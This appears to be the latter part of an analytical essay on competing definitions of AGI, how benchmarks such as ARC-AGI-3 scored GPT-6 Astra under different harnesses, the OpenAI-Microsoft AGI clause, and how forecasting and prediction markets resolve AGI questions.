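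Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an average lets strength in one ability make up for the total absence of another. He used a family of averages that treat weaknesses more or less severely. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, each out of 100, then

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. As p approaches minus infinity, it becomes the minimum rule. The table shows the results of three of these rules for GPT-5's published scores and for a hypothetical GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories.

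| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for storing memories |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Minimum | 0% | 30% |

Giving GPT-5 a modest memory would barely change its average score, but it would raise its geometric mean from zero to more than half of the score required for AGI.

Fourati reported a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, not 0%, because he replaced each zero with a tiny positive number. He also started from a slightly higher total of 58%. With the published scores, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of 15%, while replacing it with 1% gives 39%. No memory test could tell a system with 0.0001% from one with 1%, so the result depends mostly on an arbitrary choice of replacement number. The same problem affects his preferred measure, which averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

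Neither the minimum nor the average matches how we judge people. Under the minimum rule, a brilliant blind person might score zero overall because they scored zero for visual processing. Under the average, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, even though it would be severely impaired. They sensibly recommended reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

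However, the rule for combining scores doesn't affect which systems count as AGI. A system can average 100% only if it scores 100% on every ability, and then its geometric mean and minimum are also 100%. The rule affects only the overall scores of systems that fall short, so "GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI" is a much weaker claim than "GPT-5 is not an AGI".

A more serious problem is that a well-educated adult might not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues conceded that the maximum represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. A system could therefore match most graduates and still fail. Burnell and colleagues complained that existing attempts to measure AGI lacked robust comparisons with people, and cited this one as an example. In its defence, the tests are adapted from ones that psychologists have used on people for decades. That is a good reason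 to trust them for people, but it doesn't show that they measure the same abilities in a machine.

Researchers also disagree about whether saved notes should count as memory. A chatbot can seem to remember last week's conversation if other software saves a summary and adds it to the text the model reads. Hendrycks and colleagues regarded such workarounds as hiding a weakness, and thought they would fail for tasks that take days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. They acknowledged the drawback that a model would then seem more intelligent in better software. For a current product with saved notes, up to 10 points could depend on which approach is used.

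### OpenAI's charter and paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition sets a threshold, but the charter doesn't include a test for whether a system has met it.

The best evidence would come from a trial in which the AI and experienced workers did the same representative sample of real tasks from many occupations, with the same information and tools. Judges would mark the results without knowing which were the AI's. The researchers would also have to record how much help the AI needed, because a system that relies on an accountant to check every figure isn't highly autonomous.

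They would then have to decide what "most" means. Suppose, with invented figures, that desk jobs make up 40% of all jobs but earn 60% of all pay. A system that outperformed people at every desk job but no others would cover most work by pay but not by number of jobs. They would also have to decide whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues took OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company didn't mean to include it, but the charter's wording doesn't exclude it.

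Employment figures would be weaker evidence. A company might keep its staff because the law requires a human signature or because customers prefer people, even if a machine could do the work better. It might also replace them with a worse machine that costs less. Sarma and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties with a similar definition that focuses on how well a system does the tasks and leaves out autonomy and economic effects.

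Nobody has measured GPT-4 against the charter, but it clearly fell short. Even Sébastien Bubeck thought it couldn't hold a programmer's job without a memory. Morris and colleagues thought the charter's threshold best matched "Exceptional AGI", three levels above the chatbots of 2023. GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, and it can't be judged against the charter without a trial across many occupations.

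The main objection is that economic value isn't the same as intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. A bigger problem is that the charter refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't require a unified system, as Metaculus does. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms. A modern fleet of self-driving tractors and harvesters could outperform them at much of the valuable work of that time, but nobody would call the fleet a general intelligence.

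Defenders reply that AGI matters largely because of its effect on work, so a definition should measure that effect directly. David Mathers had made a similar point against the weak AGI tests. The charter's definition suits someone forecasting the effect on jobs, but they would have to fix a reference year, because a job makes up a smaller part of the economy's value once machines do it cheaply. The Forecasting Research Institute fixed the year in its survey by comparing AI with how people performed in 2025.

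### Chollet's definition: how efficiently a system learns

A system might do almost every existing job and still be unable to learn a new one. The AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills. On this view, a test score shows skill, which a developer can achieve with enough training data. If two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from 100 games and the other from ten million, the first learned far more efficiently. A fair comparison must also allow for what each program knew at the start, because one with a built-in book of openings would need less practice.

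Of the four weak AGI tests, the one based on Montezuma's Revenge comes closest to this idea, because it limits how long the system can play. The SAT test doesn't measure learning. Chollet would give GPT-4 much less credit for its 700 in mathematics than he would give a system that scored lower after reading a single textbook.

Chollet's definition treats AGI as a matter of degree and sets no pass mark. He devised a series of benchmarks, called ARC-AGI, to measure it. In the early versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and memorising old answers helps little because each puzzle uses a different rule.

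Language models were slow to master the ARC puzzles. According to Fourati, GPT-5 solved about 10% to 18% of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, depending on its settings. He took the closeness of this result to his own score of 24% for GPT-5 as support for his measure. However, the two percentages measure different things and could easily be close by coincidence. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition reached 24% on a private set of puzzles. Systems have improved quickly since then, and in September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the newer, interactive ARC-AGI-3 under its standard conditions.

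Critics object that a benchmark made of abstract puzzles may measure only skill at abstract puzzles. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and that ordinary people solve them without practice, so a system that can't must be missing something. This is a good reason to treat a low score as evidence of a weakness, but it helps less in interpreting a high score, because a developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The score may then reflect the kind of skill gained through training that Chollet wanted to exclude. The benchmark's makers have responded by releasing new versions that earlier training doesn't prepare a model for, but scores on different versions can't be compared.

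### The claim that AGI is already here

In 2023, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that GPT-4 and its main competitors were already AGIs. According to Morris and colleagues, the two regarded generality as the essential property of AGI. The models could discuss many topics, do many tasks, work in several languages, handle more than text, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples, a combination that no earlier AI had.

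Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is crucial but thought that a system also has to perform well. A model that can attempt any mathematical problem still falls short if it often gets the answer wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could answer that most people are bad at mathematics too, and that nobody doubts their general intelligence. Morris and colleagues placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at their own first level, "Emerging AGI", so the two sides mostly disagreed about whether that level should be called AGI.

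Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks defended a similar conclusion in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. Models were far stronger by then, which makes the conclusion easier to defend, because complaints about GPT-4's arithmetic or its reading of diagrams no longer apply to the best of them. Supporters can also argue that it would be unfair to require a machine to have no weaknesses before calling it "general", because no human is good at everything. A physicist, for example, may be unable to write a poem or repair a car.

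The comparison with the physicist works for specialised skills but not for basic ones. People differ in what they have learned, but nearly all of them can remember yesterday and get better at a job over several months. A system that has read far more than any physicist but can't do these things has a gap that specialisation doesn't explain. The patient with amnesia, whom supporters might cite, is still generally intelligent, but she is an exception among people, and we know what she could do before her injury.

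Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined a simplified version of the claim, which holds that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also refers to a "well-educated adult", but it requires a system to match that adult in all ten abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing memories, so it fails this definition even though it supports the claim about many tasks. Someone who concludes that a system is as capable as an educated adult because it is better at many things has switched from one standard to the other.

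A supporter can reply that the stricter definitions are too demanding, since a machine that does most of what educated people do for a living is remarkable whether or not it remembers like a person. Aguilera Briones accepted that this argument has force, but noted that it supports a choice of definition rather than a finding about the machine. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much stricter definition, which requires AI to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills. Even a perfect score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition wouldn't meet that standard.

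### How easily people could check each definition

Aguilera Briones also rated the main kinds of definition by how well they would serve as public standards. One of his criteria was whether competent people could turn a definition into a test and agree on the result. He rated the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Chollet highly on this criterion because both come with concrete tasks. He rated DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's charter as partly checkable. He gave the same rating to the claim that a system outperforms people, because anyone can test it once the tasks are named, but the person making the claim usually chooses them.

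He rated DeepMind's levels, the ten abilities and Chollet's view high for breadth, the charter partial, and the claim of outperforming people low because a favourable choice of tasks could satisfy it. No definition got the top rating on all five of his criteria.

These are one person's ratings, and other people have yet to apply his criteria independently. The high rating for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition seems generous. They wrote that different people could reach their own estimates of a system's score, and two careful examiners could disagree by 10 points over saved notes alone. Examiners could more easily agree about an ARC-AGI score, but they might still disagree about whether it shows efficient learning.

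The table gives each definition's verdict on GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and includes weak AGI for comparison. "Checkable" gives Aguilera Briones's rating of whether people could agree on the result of a test.

| Definition | Kind | Checkable | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI (Metaculus) | Threshold | Not rated | Did not pass all four tests | Undecided |
| DeepMind's levels | Graded, with "Competent AGI" closest to the usual meaning | Partly | "Emerging AGI", by estimate | Not measured |
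| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Graded, with AGI at 100% | High | 27% | Not measured; GPT-5 scored 57% |
| OpenAI's charter | Threshold | Partly | Not measured, but clearly fell short | Not measured |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | Graded, with no pass mark | High | Not measured on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Threshold, with no set test | Partly, for similar claims | AGI | AGI, if GPT-4 was |

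## Who decides that an AGI threshold has been met

Even a carefully worded forecasting question needs somebody to decide whether a system has met its threshold. For weak AGI, a demonstration or a statement from the developers can be enough, but if the claim is disputed, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it.

### The weak AGI question after GPT-6 Astra

Metaculus still listed the question as open on 26 October 2026, more than seven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and nobody appears to have published a ruling on Astra by then. The open listing doesn't mean that the judges had decided against Astra. Joey Krug's video covered only the Atari game, and the headline scores from Astra's launch were for other tests.

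A statement from OpenAI about the four tests would be the quickest way to resolve the question. A general claim to have built AGI doesn't satisfy the criteria. Most people would probably believe OpenAI if it said that Astra could do SAT mathematics. They would have less reason to believe it about the Turing test unless OpenAI had put Astra in front of expert judges, which would take some organising. A company also may not want to advertise how well its product can pass as a person.

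If people disputed the statement, the three judges would first have to agree on how to vote. For example, they might all accept that Astra passed the Winograd schemas and the SAT, but the author might think it failed the Turing test and one expert might think it failed Montezuma's Revenge.

| | Winograd schemas | SAT | Turing test | Montezuma's Revenge | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
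| First expert | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Second expert | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Majority | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If they vote test by test, Astra passes every test and the question resolves, but if they vote once on the whole, Astra loses two to one. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise whenever several judges decide a case that depends on more than one issue. The Metaculus criteria call for a ruling on whether a system "satisfies the resolution criteria", which suggests a single vote on the whole, but they don't rule out voting test by test.

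The criteria also don't provide for anyone to vote or choose the experts in Anthony's place, though he left the question open until 2200. Metaculus administrators would presumably step in, as they did when people asked what kind of Turing test the question meant.

### Two scores for one model

A judge may also have to choose between several results for the same system. On the day of Astra's release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the system on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

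ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on people, who could solve all of them.

The scores differ because ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. Astra plays through a series of separate requests, and the harness determines what it keeps from one to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, it gets back its earlier reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read, and the software condenses conversations that grow too long.

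ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The table gives each score with the cost of the run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
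| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, max and high. At the same setting, the Provider Adapter added between 36 and 60 points. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. One plausible reason is that a model with only its notes must repeatedly work out how the game behaves, and does this better with more effort. Runs at higher effort cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

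Both scores are correct. The Standard harness is the neutral one, so 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models. Astra scored 99.9% when it kept its reasoning, which is arguably the fairer comparison with people, since they could remember their earlier moves.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that Astra's record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization". That doesn't match ARC Prize's account, in which the second harness changes what Astra can remember, not the wording of its instructions. Live Science also repeated a Fortune report that OpenAI gave the score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists, then as 99.9% on its website. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, attributed this and other changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get the highest score.

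In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI apparently replaced the max-effort score with the high-effort one. Choosing the best of these four settings can have raised the score by at most 1.5 points, much less than the effect of the harness.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that even a full score would not prove that a system was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no set of games can show that a system could learn every such skill. The games are also closed worlds in which the same move always has the same effect, unlike most settings in which people learn. Once a model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark can't measure how far it still is from AGI.

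Suppose someone had forecast that an AI would "solve ARC-AGI-3" in 2026. A judge who insisted on the Standard harness would say Astra hadn't done it, while one who allowed any harness would probably say it had. A judge who took "solve" to mean 100% would reject both scores. A fourth might care about efficiency. Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, which that judge could consider either good enough or just short.

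Forecasting sites can avoid most of this. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) specified the benchmark version (ARC-AGI-2), the leaderboard column that would settle the question, and the date forecasting would stop.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

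Brockman's other remarks were more guarded. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

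OpenAI was more cautious still. Its launch page didn't call Astra an AGI, as Goldstuck pointed out in *AI is now superior to humans*. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, chief executive Sam Altman had said that AGI was at best "an irrelevant marketing term". The press dropped some of this caution, for example in the title of Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

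According to *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick, Brockman argued that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, through the same software people use. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar case for GPT-4, arguing that generality is what matters. Blick objected that nobody can refute a claim about AGI as long as AGI is a feeling.

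Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts the exchange and criticises Huang for not defining AGI and Marcus for asking for abilities closer to superintelligence.

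Forrester, a research and consulting firm, agreed that AGI had arrived. Unlike Huang, it had published its criteria, a year before Astra. Forrester's criteria describe AGI as software that can act autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Forrester judged that Astra was "just barely" over the threshold for two of the three abilities, and that current models could already collaborate, though unreliably.

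But Forrester based its conclusion on a second, easier standard. It had divided AGI into stages, and the first requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision. Astra could meet that description without acting autonomously across domains, which Forrester's definition of AGI requires. Publishing criteria in advance prevents a judge from inventing them to fit the result, but a judge who has published two sets can still choose between them once the result is known.

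OpenAI's charter sets a different standard, based on economically valuable work. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer, noted that OpenAI hadn't published a launch score for GDPval, its own test of tasks from 44 occupations. Live Science reported that Astra ranked significantly lower than OpenAI's previous model on a version of the test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. This is some evidence against a large improvement in office work, but it doesn't settle whether Astra meets the charter's standard. As Tech Trenches acknowledged, GDPval tests single tasks, not jobs that last for months.

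Brockman's claim and the one in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* were both hedged, and both came from people with a financial interest in the model. Neither came with a pass mark that anyone could check. Microsoft's researchers didn't need one, because they were making a claim of degree. Brockman said that OpenAI had arrived, which implies that Astra had crossed a threshold, but he didn't say what the threshold was.

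He did make one prediction that people can check, which is that anyone looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". If they do, it will show that people came to use the word as he does, perhaps because Astra proved very capable or because OpenAI and Nvidia kept using it that way.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The contract that Brockman mentioned was OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, in which a lot of money had depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI used to say on its website that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before then. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the claim.

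Tech Trenches, relying on press reports, writes that the two companies agreed in 2023 to tie AGI in their contract to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. Accountants can measure profit already earned, but if the contract referred to what the systems *could* generate, somebody would have had to forecast their earnings, perhaps years ahead.

Profit is no better than economic value as a measure of general intelligence. A company with a true AGI might earn much less than $100 billion if several competitors also had one and undercut each other's prices.

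In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the definition of AGI they would use.

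The two companies had more at stake in the definition of AGI than almost anyone, but on 27 April 2026 they removed AGI from the revenue terms and used a date instead. Under the new wording, which Tech Trenches quotes, OpenAI's payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Tech Trenches pointed out that Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days after the change. The change may have freed him to say what he had thought for some time, because under the old terms a casual remark by OpenAI's president could have started an expensive dispute with Microsoft. It may also have freed him to use the word as advertising. OpenAI had confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so it had other reasons to want attention.

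Aguilera Briones argued that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should also ask who wrote it, who may revise it, who certifies that it has been met, and who gains from the verdict. He compared a definition from a company with a stake in the outcome to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be sound but shouldn't be taken on trust. On this view, the expert panel was an improvement on OpenAI's board because the certifiers would have been independent. But the two companies could still revise the arrangement by agreement, and they did so after six months.

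### Bets on what experts or companies will say

The same difficulties arise on betting sites, where the people who disagree about a verdict also stand to win or lose by it. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* started from the Metaculus forecast but did not use its procedure. Victor Li, who created the market, said he would settle it on 1 January 2026, resolving it as "yes" if he believed that weak AGI existed and a majority of industry experts agreed.

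Some traders disliked this rule. One compared it to asking a car salesman how good the car is. Another, Noa Nabeshima, asked whether the market could resolve as "yes" if nobody had run a Turing test of the Loebner kind. Li implied that it could, as long as he and most experts thought the system qualified. Nabeshima also asked about a system that experts considered weak AGI but that definitely couldn't solve Montezuma's Revenge. Li's rule seems to allow a "yes" for that system, while the Metaculus criteria clearly don't.

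Li admitted that "the majority of industry experts" was vague and promised to use common sense. He had also bet on "no" in his own market, explaining that he expected weak AGI to exist by the deadline but doubted that the experts would recognise it. He was therefore betting on an opinion that he would later have to assess himself. A trader who had correctly predicted what AI could do might have lost, whichever way Li ruled in January 2026.

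In March 2025, traders on Manifold put the chance of a "yes" at 29%. Four months later, forecasters on Metaculus gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving by almost the same date. The similarity is surprising, because the Manifold rule didn't require a system to pass any test. Perhaps the traders expected experts to be strict, or many of them took their estimate from Metaculus.

Other markets depend on what a company announces instead of on experts. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people bet real money, offer these markets. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* and *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* each show a different Kalshi rule, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* gives Polymarket's. Brockman's briefing shows how much the differences between these rules could matter.

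| Market | What has to happen | Would Brockman's remarks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially announces, explicitly, that it has achieved AGI; "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count | Probably not, since he gave a personal opinion and OpenAI made no official announcement |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the only source | Probably not, though the rule doesn't say what form the announcement must take |
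| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI "or an official representative" announces that it has created an AGI; a consensus of credible reporting also counts | Arguably, because he is OpenAI's president and some of the press reported that AGI had arrived |

Polymarket's rule is the hardest to apply because its two sources can conflict. OpenAI's launch page suggests the answer is "no", but a reader who saw only headlines might answer "yes". ClearMarket's page *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the market's rule as having multiple sources and no tie-break. Disputes go to UMA, a system in which holders of its digital tokens vote on the outcome.

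Prediction markets have faced this kind of conflict before. *When prediction markets fail*, an article from the investment firm a16z crypto, describes bets of more than $6 million on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so official information and credible reporting pointed to different winners. In another market, people bet over $200 million on whether the Ukrainian president would wear a suit. The BBC and other outlets called his outfit a suit, and the market first resolved as "yes", but UMA's voters then changed the result to "no". People are unlikely to find it easier to agree on what counts as AGI.

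Announcement markets also depend on what a company says rather than on what its systems can do. OpenAI could settle all three with one sentence, whatever Astra can do, or it could build a much more capable system and never call it AGI. Anyone at OpenAI who helps draft the announcement would know the answer before other traders. Kalshi bars people with inside information from betting on the first of its two markets.

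### How to word a question so that a stranger could settle it

A question about AI is easier to settle if its author has decided these things before anyone knows the result. For example, the forecast that an AI will "solve ARC-AGI-3" could become:

> Will ARC Prize report by 31 December 2027 that one AI model scored at least 95% on the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-3, using the Standard harness as described on 3 September 2026? If ARC Prize stops running that harness, the result will depend on the highest score it has reported by then. A Metaculus administrator with no forecast on the question will announce the result by 31 January 2028.

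Two people who disagree about AGI could still agree on the answer to this question. Astra's score of 62.7% is below the 95% pass mark, and its 99.9% came from a harness the question doesn't accept. Setting the mark below 100% avoids an argument over whether one missed level matters. A forecaster who thinks the other harness is fairer can ask a second question that uses it.

The example has separate deadlines for the report and the ruling, but the weak AGI question has no deadline for a ruling. Question writers should also specify whether the date of an event or the date of its publication counts. According to a16z crypto, traders who correctly predicted the day a US government shutdown would end lost their bets because the official website named in the rules wasn't updated until the next day.

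When a test has a time limit, the question's author has to say how time is counted. Adding "not counting pauses" or "including pauses" to the weak AGI question's 100-hour limit would have prevented the argument over Krug's harness.

A test can also disappear, as the Loebner contest did, so it is safer to describe the test than to name a prize. The Metaculus question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test does this by requiring at least two hours of conversation, judges with expert knowledge of how AI systems fail, and human participants who try to make the AI lose.

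The Metaculus question also requires at least half the judges to rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. If there are five humans and one AI, and each judge names one suspected impostor, the AI passes even if half the judges identify it. Judges guessing at random would identify it only one time in six. The pass mark is therefore lenient, although the other conditions are strict. A forecaster can work this out beforehand, but Metaculus administrators still have to decide whether a particular test was well designed, which no wording could settle in advance.

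The rules for changing a question's text also matter. Metaculus removed the limit on SAT papers from the weak AGI question. It could instead have left that question unchanged and opened a new one, so that each forecast still applied to the wording the forecaster had read.

A question that names a harness and a leaderboard is precise, but it is far from what most people want to know about AGI. One solution is to ask the precise question and the broader one separately. Manifold's market on whether the Metaculus question about general AI is too weak does this, because its creator gives his verdict only after some system has met the Metaculus criteria. His decision will be as subjective as Brockman's, but it can't affect the date on which the system passed the tests.
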